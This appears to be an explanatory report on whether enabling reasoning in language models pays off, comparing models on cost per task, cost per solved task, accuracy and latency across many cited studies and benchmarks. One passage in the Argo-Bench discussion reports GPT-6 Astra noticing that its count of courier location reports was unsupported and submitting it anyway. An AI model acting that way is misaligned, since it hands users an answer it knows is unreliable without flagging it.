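Companies often change models without choosing a new reasoning setting. Microsoft's *Not all model upgrades are upgrades* (2026) describes 150 runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the newer Sonnet 5 each did 15 tasks five times. Twelve were software architecture tasks, and three were upgrades of SharePoint projects.

| | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
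| Architecture: completed | 75% | 75% |
| Architecture: output quality | 90% | 78% |
| Architecture: average cost per run | $0.54 | $0.47 |
| Code upgrades: completed | 60% | 100% |
| Code upgrades: average cost per run | $0.55 | $2.01 |

Sonnet 5 costs a third less per token, but its median token use was at least ten times as high on both kinds of work. On the code upgrades, the extra tokens made it almost four times as expensive. It was still cheaper on the architecture tasks, perhaps because many of the extra tokens were cached input, which costs a tenth as much as new input. Its token use was also erratic. One run of an architecture task used 16,000 tokens, and another run of the same task used 6.6 million.

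Neither model got the configuration right in any run, so the code upgrades described as "completed" were not fully correct. The documentation left out several of the necessary changes, and Microsoft concludes that filling gaps in the documentation may help more than changing models.

This experiment compares model versions and does not directly measure the effect of reasoning. The author, Waldek Mastykarz, confirmed in a comment that he left both models at their default reasoning levels. Even so, a company that moved all its work to Sonnet 5 because of its price and benchmark scores would have improved one kind of work and made the other worse.

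### Running a paired test

The paired test recommended for instruction following, which compares results with reasoning on and off, also works for a company's own decisions. The shop could draw a random sample of recent returns and have two employees decide the correct action for each without seeing the model's answers. The original decision isn't always a safe reference because it may have been wrong.

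The sample should include requests where the right action is to ask a question, refuse or do nothing. The shop could also copy some cases and change one fact, such as a delivery date, to see whether the decision changes when it should. If the shop plans to introduce new rules, it needs a second sample under those rules. In the Korean experiment, testing only familiar policies would have suggested that the company could safely turn reasoning off.

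The shop should set the reasoning level explicitly in both runs. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) found that requesting high effort from Claude Sonnet 5 did not cost the same as leaving the setting out. The shop should also check that the model actually reasoned. In *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (2026), a study of manufacturing tasks, Claude Opus used no reasoning tokens in any of the 12 runs with reasoning enabled. The study covered only tasks the models could already solve, so reasoning could not have improved the results.

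**Scoring.** The shop then counts the requests that reasoning fixes and those that it breaks:

*change in accuracy = (fixes − breaks) ÷ number of requests*

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 cases, 8 fixes and 1 break, a gain of 35 percentage points. McNemar's test, a standard method, gives the probability of a split this uneven if fixes and breaks were equally common.

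A gain on a small sample can be due to chance. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested GPT-5 on 77 questions from an American law school admission test. With reasoning, the model corrected four wrong answers and lost no correct ones, a gain of 5.2 points. But if reasoning had no effect, four changes would still all go in the same direction one time in eight. On 1,037 other questions, a smaller gain of 3.4 points was clear evidence of improvement.

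**Number of requests.** The sample size depends on how small a difference the shop needs to detect and how many requests switch between right and wrong. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) derives a formula for having an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level. Rearranged, it gives

*requests needed ≈ share that switch × (2.8 ÷ difference)²*

| Difference to detect | 6% of requests switch | 10% switch | 20% switch |
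|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 190 | 310 | 630 |
| 2 points | 1,200 | 2,000 | 3,900 |
| 1 point | 4,700 | 7,900 | 15,700 |

The shop could run 200 requests first to estimate the share that switch. Testing both modes on the same requests also takes far fewer requests than testing each mode on a separate sample. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of models and found that paired tests like this typically needed less than half as many cases.

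Some requests will get a different decision only because the model's answers vary between runs. If the shop's model were as unstable as the Korean model with reasoning on, about 36 of 1,200 decisions would change between two runs with identical settings. Running each request three to five times in each mode shows which mode is more consistent, and averaging the results reduces the noise. In *Choose your fighter*, Cisco's security research group Talos measures consistency as the median score minus the lowest, because unexpectedly bad answers do the most harm.

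Repeated runs can't replace a variety of requests. Microsoft ran each model 15 times on code upgrades, but used only three different upgrades. In one of them, Sonnet 4.6 failed all five times for the same reason, so those runs provide little more evidence than a single failure would. A company should therefore average the repeated runs of each request and treat them as one case. Free software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026) can then run the paired tests and calculate margins of error.

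Suppose the shop tests 1,200 returns, and reasoning corrects 48 wrong answers but makes 24 correct ones wrong. Accuracy rises by 2.0 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 3.4 points. In the water-bottle example, reasoning costs 1.95 cents per request in tokens and waiting time, and each mistake costs $3.33, so reasoning has to improve accuracy by at least 0.59 points to break even. The low end of the interval just meets that threshold, so the shop should turn reasoning on.

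If reasoning had fixed 40 returns and broken 32, the gain would be 0.7 points, with an interval from about −0.7 to 2.1. The shop could turn reasoning on, since the estimate is slightly above the threshold, but it would expect to save less than half a cent per request. Testing thousands more returns would be worthwhile only if the shop handled a very large number of returns.

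## What a completed task costs

The break-even rule depends on the extra cost of reasoning, which in the earlier examples came from a token price and an assumed number of tokens. A company can easily look up the price, but the number of tokens is harder to predict because models differ in how long they reason and how many calls they make, and failed attempts also use tokens.

### Prices per token

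OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Sol, the same prices as in the water-bottle example. Most of the prices below come from *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs 50%* (Franzen, 22 September 2026). The price of Claude Opus 5.5 follows from Franzen's remark that Sol costs half as much, and GPT-6 Astra's price comes from OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. The last column shows the cost of the water-bottle example's 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, which include reasoning.

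| Model | Input, per million | Output, per million | A million water-bottle requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $450 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.60 | $600 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 | $3.75 | $3,375 |
| GLM-5.3 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $5,000 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | $2 | $6 | $7,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 | $9,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $2 | $10 | $9,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $18,000 |
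| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $45,000 |

Some of these prices depend on when a company buys. DeepSeek charges twice as much during peak hours, and Google will double the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 January 2027.

### The same work, different numbers of tokens

The last column assumes that every model writes the same number of tokens, but in practice the number varies widely. *Organizing LLM Inference for Aggregate Predictions from Behavioral Data* (2026) records what five models cost for the same 80,000 judgments. Reasoning made up 70% to 90% of Qwen's output tokens and at most 0.1% of Claude Sonnet's. With the judgments grouped into batches, Qwen cost $74.47, Sonnet $47.80, GPT $38.96, GLM $21.96 and Gemini $17.97. The paper attributes this fourfold spread to reasoning, but that can't be the whole explanation, since Sonnet hardly reasoned and still cost more than twice as much as GLM. Without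 batching, Qwen cost $234.93. Batching cut that by about two thirds, but switching to Gemini or GLM would have saved more, even without batching.

Artificial Analysis now measures this difference directly. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) began reporting a cost per task, the total cost of running its Intelligence Index (a collection of difficult benchmarks) divided by the number of tasks. The figure covers attempts, whether or not they succeed. Three comparisons show how poorly token prices predict it:

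| Comparison | Ratio of token prices | Ratio of costs per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 to Claude Opus 4.8, maximum effort | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra to Claude Sonnet 5, low effort | 5 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 to GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | 8 to 10 | about 50 |

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reports that Sonnet 5 cost $2.29 per task. Opus 4.8 cost about $1.97 per task, even though its tokens are more expensive, according to The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases*. Sonnet 5 also cost almost twice as much per task as Sonnet 4.6, at the same token price. It wrote only about 40% more output tokens than Sonnet 4.6, but it took about three times as many turns on tests of office work, and each turn sends the conversation to the model again as input.

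Those figures use Sonnet 5's standard price at its release, $3 and $15. Anthropic was then offering a temporary price of $2 and $10, which it made permanent in August, as Franzen reports. At that price, the same tokens would cost about $1.53 per task. Sonnet 5 is therefore now about 22% cheaper per task than Opus 4.8, although its token prices are 60% lower.

The second comparison uses Artificial Analysis' figures of $0.82 per task for GPT-6 Astra and $0.51 for Sonnet 5. The third compares Sonnet 5 with GPT-5.6 Luna, using the $0.01 per task given for Luna in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Luna vs Claude Sonnet 5*. Because the $0.01 is rounded, Sonnet 5 could cost anywhere from about 34 to 100 times as much as Luna.

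### Reasoning on and off

Sonnet 5 with reasoning off cost $0.42 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Terra vs Claude Sonnet 5*. Maximum effort costs 3.6 to 5.5 times as much, depending on which of Sonnet 5's two prices the $0.42 reflects. The results for the two settings also come from slightly different versions of the index.

Turning reasoning off may not give the lowest cost. In the later comparison with Luna, the cheapest of six Sonnet 5 configurations was reasoning at low effort, at $0.51. If those six still included the non-reasoning version, it cost at least as much as low-effort reasoning. This is possible because Claude's effort setting also affects tool calls and answer length, and Artificial Analysis ran the non-reasoning version at high effort. A company that turns off reasoning but leaves effort high may save less than it expects.

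These figures don't predict what a simple return would cost. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists long business projects in the current index, in which a model may take up to 500 turns. Even the $0.42 for Sonnet 5 with reasoning off would pay for 93 direct calls in the water-bottle example.

*Limited Marginal Benefit of Reasoning-Heavy LLM Deployment in ESG Narrative Scoring* (2026) gives costs for a more ordinary office job, scoring Japanese companies' reports on environmental, social and governance matters. GPT-5.5 with reasoning on cost $0.849 per company. Three models from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, all with reasoning off, cost a combined $0.151 per company. The study did not run GPT-5.5 with reasoning off, so part of the difference comes from the choice of model. For 199 companies, the totals would be about $169 and $30. The $139 difference would matter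 little if the more expensive model saved an analyst a day's work.

### From attempts to completed tasks

The cost per completed task is total spending, including failed attempts, divided by the number of tasks done correctly. Unlike cost per task, it accounts for whether the work was right. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) uses the same measure for a data-analysis system and includes the cost of both models when a small one passes a question to a larger one.

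If failures are free to detect and attempts are independent, a simple formula gives this cost. Let *c* be the average cost of an attempt and *p* the chance that it succeeds. The company always pays for the first attempt, and with probability 1 − *p* it has to start again, facing the same expected cost *E* as before:

*E = c + (1 − p) × E*, so *E = c ÷ p*

If each attempt costs 10 cents and half of them succeed, a completed task costs 20 cents on average. The average has to include failed attempts, which can cost more than successful ones because models often write more when they are going wrong.

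By this formula, reasoning lowers the cost per completed task only if it raises the success rate by a larger factor than it raises the cost of each call. In the water-bottle example, reasoning doubles the cost of a call. If a direct call is right 95% of the time, the shop would spend less by making direct calls and retrying the failures, even if reasoning were always right. But if reasoning raised the success rate on a hard task from 20% to 50%, it would cut the cost of a completed task from $0.0225 to $0.0180.

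*Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) simulates a food delivery company in New York and gives models 210 tasks, such as banning fraudulent accounts, forecasting costs and allocating bonuses to couriers. The models have to find the facts in a database of 235 tables. A model solves a task if it scores at least 95 out of 100. The table shows its results for each model at the highest reasoning effort tested, and the last column divides cost by success rate.

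| Model | Model calls per task | Cost per task | Solved | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 39 | $0.06 | 7.6% | $0.79 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24 | $0.49 | 24.8% | $1.98 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 125 | $0.42 | 17.6% | $2.39 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 38 | $0.85 | 17.6% | $4.83 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23 | $2.71 | 27.6% | $9.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 77 | $3.74 | 28.6% | $13.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82 | $4.71 | 34.8% | $13.53 |
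| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55 | $2.08 | 9.5% | $21.89 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 197 | $3.94 | 16.7% | $23.59 |

GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 have identical token prices, but a solved task costs four and a half times as much with Sonnet 5. Gemini 3.8 Flash has less than half their token price but is the most expensive model in the table, largely because it makes so many calls. Sonnet 5.5 costs a fifth less per task than Opus 5.5 but solves fewer tasks, so the two cost about the same per solved task. Each task was run only once, so the solved rates are uncertain by up to 8 points and only the larger differences are meaningful.

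The benefit of more reasoning effort varied by model. The last increase in effort raised Sonnet 5.5's average score by 11.5 points and Opus 5.5's by 4.0, while Gemini 3.8 Flash showed no detectable gain beyond medium effort.

Failures can also reverse a ranking of models on a simpler task. *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026) tested models on writing database queries. GPT-4o ranked first on accuracy and speed combined, but it cost more than twice as much per valid query as Gemini 3 Flash. The paper attributes this difference to failed queries and the extra tokens they used.

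### When failures go unnoticed or repeat

GPT-6 Luna's cost per solved task is low, at $0.79, but 92% of its attempts failed. A company that chose it for that price would have to recognise which attempts had failed. Tomitsuka and colleagues can do that because they built the simulation and know the answers.

When some errors go unnoticed, their price belongs in the calculation too:

*cost = (cost per attempt + price of error × share of attempts wrong and unnoticed) ÷ (1 − share of attempts wrong and caught)*

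The next table applies this to the water-bottle request. It uses the earlier assumptions that 5% of direct calls and 3% of calls with reasoning are wrong, and that an unnoticed mistake costs $3.33. In the last row, an employee earning $20 an hour spends two minutes checking every call and catches every mistake.

| How the shop finds mistakes | Direct calls | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Software catches all of them, free | $0.0047 | $0.0093 |
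| Software catches half of them, free | $0.090 | $0.060 |
| Nobody checks | $0.171 | $0.109 |
| An employee checks every call | $0.71 | $0.70 |

Direct calls are cheaper only in the first row. When half the mistakes get through, reasoning saves 3 cents per request, more than six times what it adds to the token bill. When an employee checks everything, the choice hardly affects the total cost, because checking costs far more than either kind of call. The calculation also assumes that a failed attempt does no harm. The shop can retry a call that its software rejected, but a mistaken refund is harder to reverse.

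Retrying costs more per completed task when the same tasks keep failing. Suppose again that an attempt costs 10 cents, but now half the tasks always succeed and the other half never do. If the company gives up after five attempts, it spends 10 cents on each task that succeeds and 50 cents on each one that fails. A completed task then costs 60 cents instead of 20, and half the tasks are still unfinished.

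Real failures do cluster this way. GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of its attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, it would have solved only 2% of the tasks in all eight of eight attempts, but it actually solved about 25%. Some tasks were reliably easy for it, so its success rate on others must have been well below 61%.

One Argo-Bench task shows why retrying can be useless. The models had to count how many location reports the couriers' app had sent each month. The app reports every half hour while a courier is idle, but the database keeps only one report per hour. Of 47 completed runs by different models and effort settings, 46 got every month wrong. GPT-6 Astra identified the missing reports and wrote that its count did not establish how many the app had sent, but submitted the count anyway. Only Claude Sonnet 5.5, at extra-high effort,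 added the missing reports back. More attempts with the other models would have cost more money without changing the answer. A sentence in the database's documentation might have prevented the error.

### How the bill grows in an agent

An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly until a job is done. Each call normally sends the whole conversation again, including earlier tool results, so the input grows with every step. If the starting prompt has *B* tokens and each of *n* calls adds *a* tokens, the total input is

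*total input = n × B + a × n(n − 1) ÷ 2*

The second term grows with the square of the number of calls. Suppose the prompt has 2,000 tokens, each tool call has 50 and each result has 500. With reasoning on, each call also adds 450 reasoning tokens, which the software keeps in the conversation. The costs below use Claude Sonnet 5's current prices.

| Calls | No caching, reasoning off | No caching, reasoning on | Caching, reasoning off | Caching, reasoning on |
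|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.09 | $0.18 | $0.03 | $0.09 |
| 20 | $0.30 | $0.56 | $0.07 | $0.19 |
| 40 | $1.04 | $1.92 | $0.18 | $0.47 |

Without caching, doubling the number of calls more than triples the bill. With reasoning on, caching cuts the cost of the 40-call job by about three quarters. Anthropic charges 25% more than the normal input price to store text and 90% less to read it back. Text that the model reads twice then costs 1.35 times the normal price of one reading instead of 2 times, so storing it saves money from the first reuse. At these prices, Sonnet 5's cache lasts only five minutes, so if a customer spends ten minutes looking for an order number, the shop may have to pay to store the whole conversation again.

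Reasoning can pay for itself if it leads to fewer calls. To cost no more than the direct version, the reasoning version of the 40-call job would have to finish in 28 calls without caching, or 18 with it. The threshold is lower with caching because skipping a call saves mostly repeated input, which is cheap to read from a cache, while new reasoning still costs the full output price. The reasoning models in VitaBench took 61 turns on average compared with 70 for the others, a much smaller reduction than either threshold requires. On token costs alone, then, reasoning usually makes an agent more expensive, and a higher success rate has to make up the difference.

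If one request in a GPT-5.6 session exceeds about 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by half for the whole session, according to DoiT, a cloud consultancy. OpenAI also halves both prices for work that can wait up to 24 hours. If the same discount applies to GPT-6 Sol, a water-bottle request with reasoning would cost $0.0045, the same as an immediate direct call.

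### A larger model or more reasoning

A company with money to spend on accuracy could buy reasoning or a larger model that answers directly. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) compared the two using the same amount of computation in *Scale or Reason?* (first titled *When Does Reasoning Matter?*). They had one large model, Qwen3-235B, answer the same prompts with reasoning on and off. They then trained small models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on one set of answers or the other, so the training examples differed only in whether they contained reasoning.

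Reasoning models usually scored higher than direct models of the same size. But their outputs were 7 to 15 times as long, and computation per answer is roughly proportional to parameters times output tokens. A direct model with 14 billion parameters therefore needs less computation per answer than a reasoning model with 3 billion. The table compares the two models' average scores, with rough estimates of computation in the last row.

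| Type of task | 14B, direct | 3B, reasoning | 7B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, open-ended | 66.1 | 64.7 | 70.4 |
| General, multiple choice | 82.3 | 75.6 | 84.2 |
| Mathematics, open-ended | 53.6 | 55.4 | 66.3 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | 76.2 | 70.9 | 85.7 |
| Computation per answer | 1 | 1.5 to 3 | 3.5 to 7.5 |

The large direct model outperforms the small reasoning model on three of the four types of task and uses less computation. The 7B reasoning model outperforms both but uses several times as much computation. Boizard and colleagues conclude that a larger direct model is usually the better use of computation, except on open-ended tasks, where reasoning became competitive at 7 billion parameters and above. The format of the answer mattered more than the subject, and reasoning was an inefficient use of computation for multiple-choice questions even in law and physics.

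The open-ended tasks included IFEval, but none of the main benchmarks tested tool calls. Picking one function from a list resembles answering a multiple-choice question, which would favour a larger direct model, but this is only an analogy. The results matter most to companies that train or run their own models. Boizard and colleagues also found a compromise for these companies. When 25% to 50% of the training examples contained reasoning and were mixed with the rest, models improved at mathematics and still gave short answers.

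Companies that buy from a provider pay list prices, which may not follow computing costs. Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) found that for every effort setting of Terra, the middle model, some setting of the cheaper Luna or the more expensive Sol scored higher at no extra cost or matched its score for less. At maximum effort, Luna scored 51 on the index and Sol 59, but Luna cost about 80% less per task than Sol, which cost $1.04 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A company should therefore compare combinations of model and effort, because choosing the model first can rule out the best combination.

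### Savings outside the token bill

Reasoning can also change what a company pays to run the queries a model writes. Google's BigQuery, for example, charges for the data that a query in the database language SQL reads. Deochake and Mukhopadhyay (2025), in *Cost-Aware Text-to-SQL*, had six models write queries for 30 questions about a 230-gigabyte copy of the programming site Stack Overflow. Nearly all the queries were correct. On average, queries from reasoning models read 44.5% less data than those from non-reasoning models and cost $0.0134 each to run, compared with $0.0241.

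The saving of 1.07 cents would pay for 1,070 reasoning tokens at GPT-6 Sol's prices. Deochake and Mukhopadhyay did not measure token costs, so whether the reasoning models were cheaper overall depends on how many tokens they generated.

A few very expensive queries account for most of the difference. The median query read 1,313 megabytes with reasoning and 1,393 without, a saving equal to the price of only about 50 reasoning tokens. One query by GPT-5.1 read 36,640 megabytes. Leaving out OpenAI's two models reduces the average saving from 44.5% to about 24%. The reasoning models were also their makers' flagships, while the non-reasoning models were lighter. Each model answered each question only once.

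Deochake and Mukhopadhyay suggest that reasoning gives a model time to think of ways to read less data, such as restricting a query to certain dates. They report that reasoning models applied such filters in 89% of suitable queries, while non-reasoning models did so in 67%. But their count of missing filters is the same for both groups, 13 out of 54, so it doesn't support this explanation. They also recommend that companies have software estimate the cost of each query and reject any above a limit, which guards against the most expensive queries without requiring a reasoning model.

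The Argo-Bench costs exclude BigQuery charges, so a solved task costs more than the earlier table shows. For Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, which averaged 250 model calls per task, 57% of the BigQuery charges came from tasks where it scored below 5 out of 100.

### What companies spend

The investor Tunguz writes that Uber capped employees' AI spending after its budget ran out. He also writes that Salesforce is spending $300 million on Anthropic's tokens and has stopped hiring engineers. At Sonnet 5's prices, $300 million would pay for 33 billion water-bottle requests with reasoning, so most of that money probably goes to long jobs such as programming.

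In *Small Models Have Arrived*, the software entrepreneur French-Owen (2026) says he almost always uses the most expensive models for programming. He found GPT-5.6 Luna's results decent, though, when he had it research a person's interests and build them a news page. That task cost about $0.10 with Luna, compared with about $1 with the previous generation of mid-priced models. OpenAI has since cut Luna's prices by at least half, so the same page might now cost $0.05. French-Owen expects demand for fast, cheap models to grow quickly in business, where he thinks most work needs responsiveness more than brilliance. This is one person's experience, and he didn't measure how often Luna got the news wrong.

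Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, puts mid-tier models at 90% of the capability of flagships for a sixth of the cost. Whether the cheaper model saves money overall depends on the cost of the task and the cost of a failure. On an agent's task that costs $3 with a flagship, a mid-tier model saves $2.50. If the 10% gap in capability means ten more failures per hundred tasks, the mid-tier model is the better choice unless a failure costs more than $25. On a single call that costs $0.0090 with a flagship, the saving is $0.0075, and the same increase in failures outweighs it if each failure costs more than $0.075.

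## How much delay reasoning adds, and when it rules a model out

Reasoning can add anywhere from less than half a second to more than a minute to a response, depending on the model and the task. If a model takes longer than a company can wait, the company has to rule it out, however cheap or accurate it is.

### What a customer waits for

In a chat, the most important delay is the time to the first answer token, including any time spent reasoning. For a tool call, it is the time to the last token.

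Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists the time to the first answer token for one OpenAI model at six settings:

| Reasoning effort | Time to first answer token |
|---|---|
| Off | 1.9 s |
| Low | 3.4 s |
| Medium | 4.8 s |
| High | 8.5 s |
| Extra high | 18.7 s |
| Maximum | 46.0 s |

The model writes at a similar speed at every effort setting, roughly 104 to 122 tokens per second. Its answer starts much later at maximum effort because it writes far more reasoning first.

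A model that writes quickly can still be slow to answer. Artificial Analysis compared two reasoning models from July 2026. The model that wrote 102 tokens per second took 91.6 seconds to begin its answer and 96.5 seconds to complete an answer of about 500 tokens. The model that wrote 60 tokens per second took 10.8 seconds to begin and 19.2 seconds to complete an answer of the same length.

The times also vary between tests. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol (High) vs. Claude Opus 4.8 (Max)* gives 16.0 seconds for Sol at high effort, almost twice the figure in the table. Some such differences may come from a change in method. Until November 2026, Artificial Analysis estimated the wait from average reasoning length and output speed, but now it measures it for each request.

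A smaller model may not reduce the delay much. In *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026), a study using multiple-choice questions, GPT-5 at high effort took a median of 22.3 seconds to produce its first token, and the much smaller GPT-5 nano took 17.8 seconds. At minimal effort, both took 0.9 seconds.

Output length usually affects response time more than input length does. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) found that response time in an engineers' assistant rose steadily with output tokens but had no significant correlation with input tokens. Writing out reasoning added about two seconds. Even without it, a few short answers took unusually long. Input length does matter for very long prompts. Epoch AI found that, with reasoning off, the time to first token rose almost in proportion to prompt length for Claude models, and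 more steeply for GPT models.

### The slowest requests

A median doesn't show how long the slower half of requests take. Zhang and Qi (2026), in *Decision Models*, gave 11 model configurations 1,000 short tasks, including sorting bank customers' questions and choosing the right response or tool. In this table, the 95th percentile is the time that the slowest 5% of requests exceed.

| Model | Reasoning | Correct | Median | 95th percentile | Longest |
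|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Off | 93.7% | 4.0 s | 5.8 s | 9.9 s |
| GPT-6 Sol | Medium | 97.1% | 4.4 s | 6.8 s | 22.5 s |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Off | 78.2% | 0.3 s | 0.4 s | 0.9 s |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Medium | 96.5% | 4.9 s | 13.4 s | 73.9 s |
| StartLux AutoThink | Off | 94.4% | 0.07 s | 0.2 s | 0.8 s |
| StartLux AutoThink | When needed | 95.9% | 0.12 s | 8.6 s | 118.0 s |

StartLux AutoThink is a decision model that can reason before it chooses from a list. It reasoned on 359 of the 1,000 tasks, so its median wait reflects only the direct answers. Its average wait was 2.3 seconds, about 19 times the median.

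Reasoning raised GPT-6 Sol's score by 3.4 points and added less than half a second at the median. The delay was short because the model used only about 25 reasoning tokens per task. Its four-second wait with reasoning off is probably longer than a company would see in a simpler setup, because Zhang and Qi sent each request through OpenAI's Codex software, which added setup time and thousands of input tokens.

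Slow requests affect more customers when a job needs several calls. If delays are independent, the chance that at least one of six calls is among the slowest 5% is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. With Qwen3.8 at medium effort, about a quarter of complicated returns would then include at least one call that takes more than 13 seconds.

### Looking up financial figures

Kim and Huang (2026), in *FinRetrieval*, measured how accurately models find one number in a company's accounts, a common office task, and how long they take. One of the 500 questions asks for the medical manufacturer Stryker's amortization of intangible assets in 2020. The models could search the web and call three functions, which identified the company, listed its available figures and retrieved the value. GPT-5.2 marked the answers. Among the answers models gave when they had the functions, it marked 524 wrong. Kim and Huang checked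 all 524 and corrected 13 of the marks.

| Model | Accuracy, reasoning off | Accuracy, reasoning on | Median time, off | Median time, on | Extra seconds per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 80.2% | 89.2% | 9.9 s | 31.2 s | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.8% | 86.0% | 19.6 s | 25.0 s | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.0% | 90.8% | 21.2 s | 25.5 s | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (low and high effort) | 86.6% | 90.6% | 36.9 s | 44.5 s | 1.9 |

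Reasoning more than tripled GPT-5.2's median time but added only about a fifth to Opus's and Gemini's, and 28% to Sonnet's. Google doesn't let developers turn Gemini's reasoning off, so the Gemini row understates how much time reasoning adds.

GPT-5.2 started from a lower base partly because it searched less. With reasoning off, it searched the list of available figures 1.03 times per question, compared with 1.78 for Opus. Reasoning raised GPT-5.2's average only to 1.18, and Kim and Huang attribute most of its improvement to choosing more carefully from the results. Opus probably already spent much of its time on searches, which take time with or without reasoning.

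Kim and Huang conclude that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gains about a third as much accuracy as the other models for the same relative increase in latency. But the gap is much smaller when the added latency is measured in seconds (last column), which is how users experience it. Only GPT-5.2's gain exceeds five points, Kim and Huang's rule of thumb for a significant difference.

The best choice depends on the time limit. If the typical answer has to arrive within 20 seconds, only GPT-5.2 and Sonnet qualify, both with reasoning off, at about 80% to 82% accuracy. If the limit is 26 seconds, Opus with reasoning, the most accurate configuration, also qualifies, but GPT-5.2 with reasoning is still too slow.

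Better tools made a bigger difference than reasoning. With only web search, Opus answered 23.0% of questions correctly with reasoning off and 19.8% with it on. With the database functions, 29 of its 46 remaining errors came from mixing up reporting periods. The database labels a financial year by the year it starts, and the function descriptions didn't explain this. A sentence of documentation might prevent many of these errors without adding delay. Kim and Huang work for Daloopa, which owns the database, so they have an interest in showing that access to it matters.

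### Reading eye charts

In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (Wasif, Sandhu and Hu, 2026), reasoning turned one poor performer into one of the best but made it about 11 times slower. The models had to say which way each letter E pointed on 61-letter charts like those opticians use for people who can't read. Up to three people ran 920 trials through the ordinary chat applications, including some with a chart of normal letters as a control.

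| Model | Accuracy, fast mode | Accuracy, thinking mode | Median time, fast | Median time, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 64.1% | 96.6% | 8 s | 85 s |
| GPT | 97.0% | 93.3% | 70 s | 104 s |
| Gemini | 43.0% | 64.4% | 11 s | 46 s |

Claude improved only from 76.3% to 78.9%. GPT in its fast mode matched Grok's accuracy in thinking mode, but it took 70 seconds despite the mode's name. GPT may have done some reasoning even in this mode, since the applications don't show how much computation each mode uses.

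The testers timed the trials with stopwatches, and the times include handling the application and waiting for the model to write out its answers. These times are accurate enough to distinguish 8 seconds from 85, but small differences mean little.

A prompt that explained how to work out a letter's direction closed much of Grok's gap, raising its fast mode's score from 51.9% to 76.8%. The same explanation lowered the scores of Claude and Gemini, so a company would have to test it on each model.

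### Small devices

Reasoning takes much longer on small machines than in a data centre. *EdgeReasoning* (Kubwimana and Huang, 2025) tested models on the Jetson AGX Orin, an NVIDIA computer for robots and vehicles that runs on at most 60 watts, using questions from MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Most of the response times are estimates from a formula fitted to real runs. The formula predicted the times for 50 other questions to within 1% on average.

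Llama 3.1 8B, answering directly, took 6.6 seconds per question. A reasoning model of the same size, which DeepSeek made from Llama, took 87.2 seconds and was 5.7% more accurate. When the software cut the reasoning model short to get an answer within ten seconds, it was 34% less accurate than the direct model.

| Time limit per question | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Under 5 s | Models with 1.5 billion parameters |
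| 15 to 30 s | Direct model with 8 billion parameters |
| Over 30 s | Reasoning model with 14 billion parameters |

The boundaries are approximate. The 8B direct model can meet a limit of about seven seconds. When the software capped its output, the 14B reasoning model could finish in 21 seconds and was about as accurate as the 8B reasoning model was in 87 seconds.

Kubwimana and Huang also made the 8B reasoning model skip its reasoning by inserting a note that it had finished thinking. It was then slightly less accurate than Llama and wrote more. A company that always needs quick answers may therefore do better with a model trained to answer directly. However, these were early reasoning models, and developers have since trained many models to answer both with and without reasoning.

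### Voice, chat and hard deadlines

On a phone call, the caller hears silence until the answer starts, unless the software fills it. *AURAL* (2026) measured this wait for speech models on 256 examples. A model that wrote out its reasoning took 1.22 seconds to begin its answer. Another version reasoned in compressed internal steps instead of text and began after 0.10 seconds.

The model with written reasoning took 1.51 seconds to complete its response, only slightly longer than the 1.38 seconds of the original model, which gave longer answers. A caller would notice the difference more in how soon the answer starts than in how soon it finishes.

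*Don't Wait to Reply* (2026) reports that in simulated text-based medical consultations, two Qwen3 models were most accurate with about 400 reasoning tokens per turn. That much reasoning took about four seconds after each message, which would add about 40 seconds to a ten-turn conversation. The experiment didn't measure how many customers would leave during those pauses.

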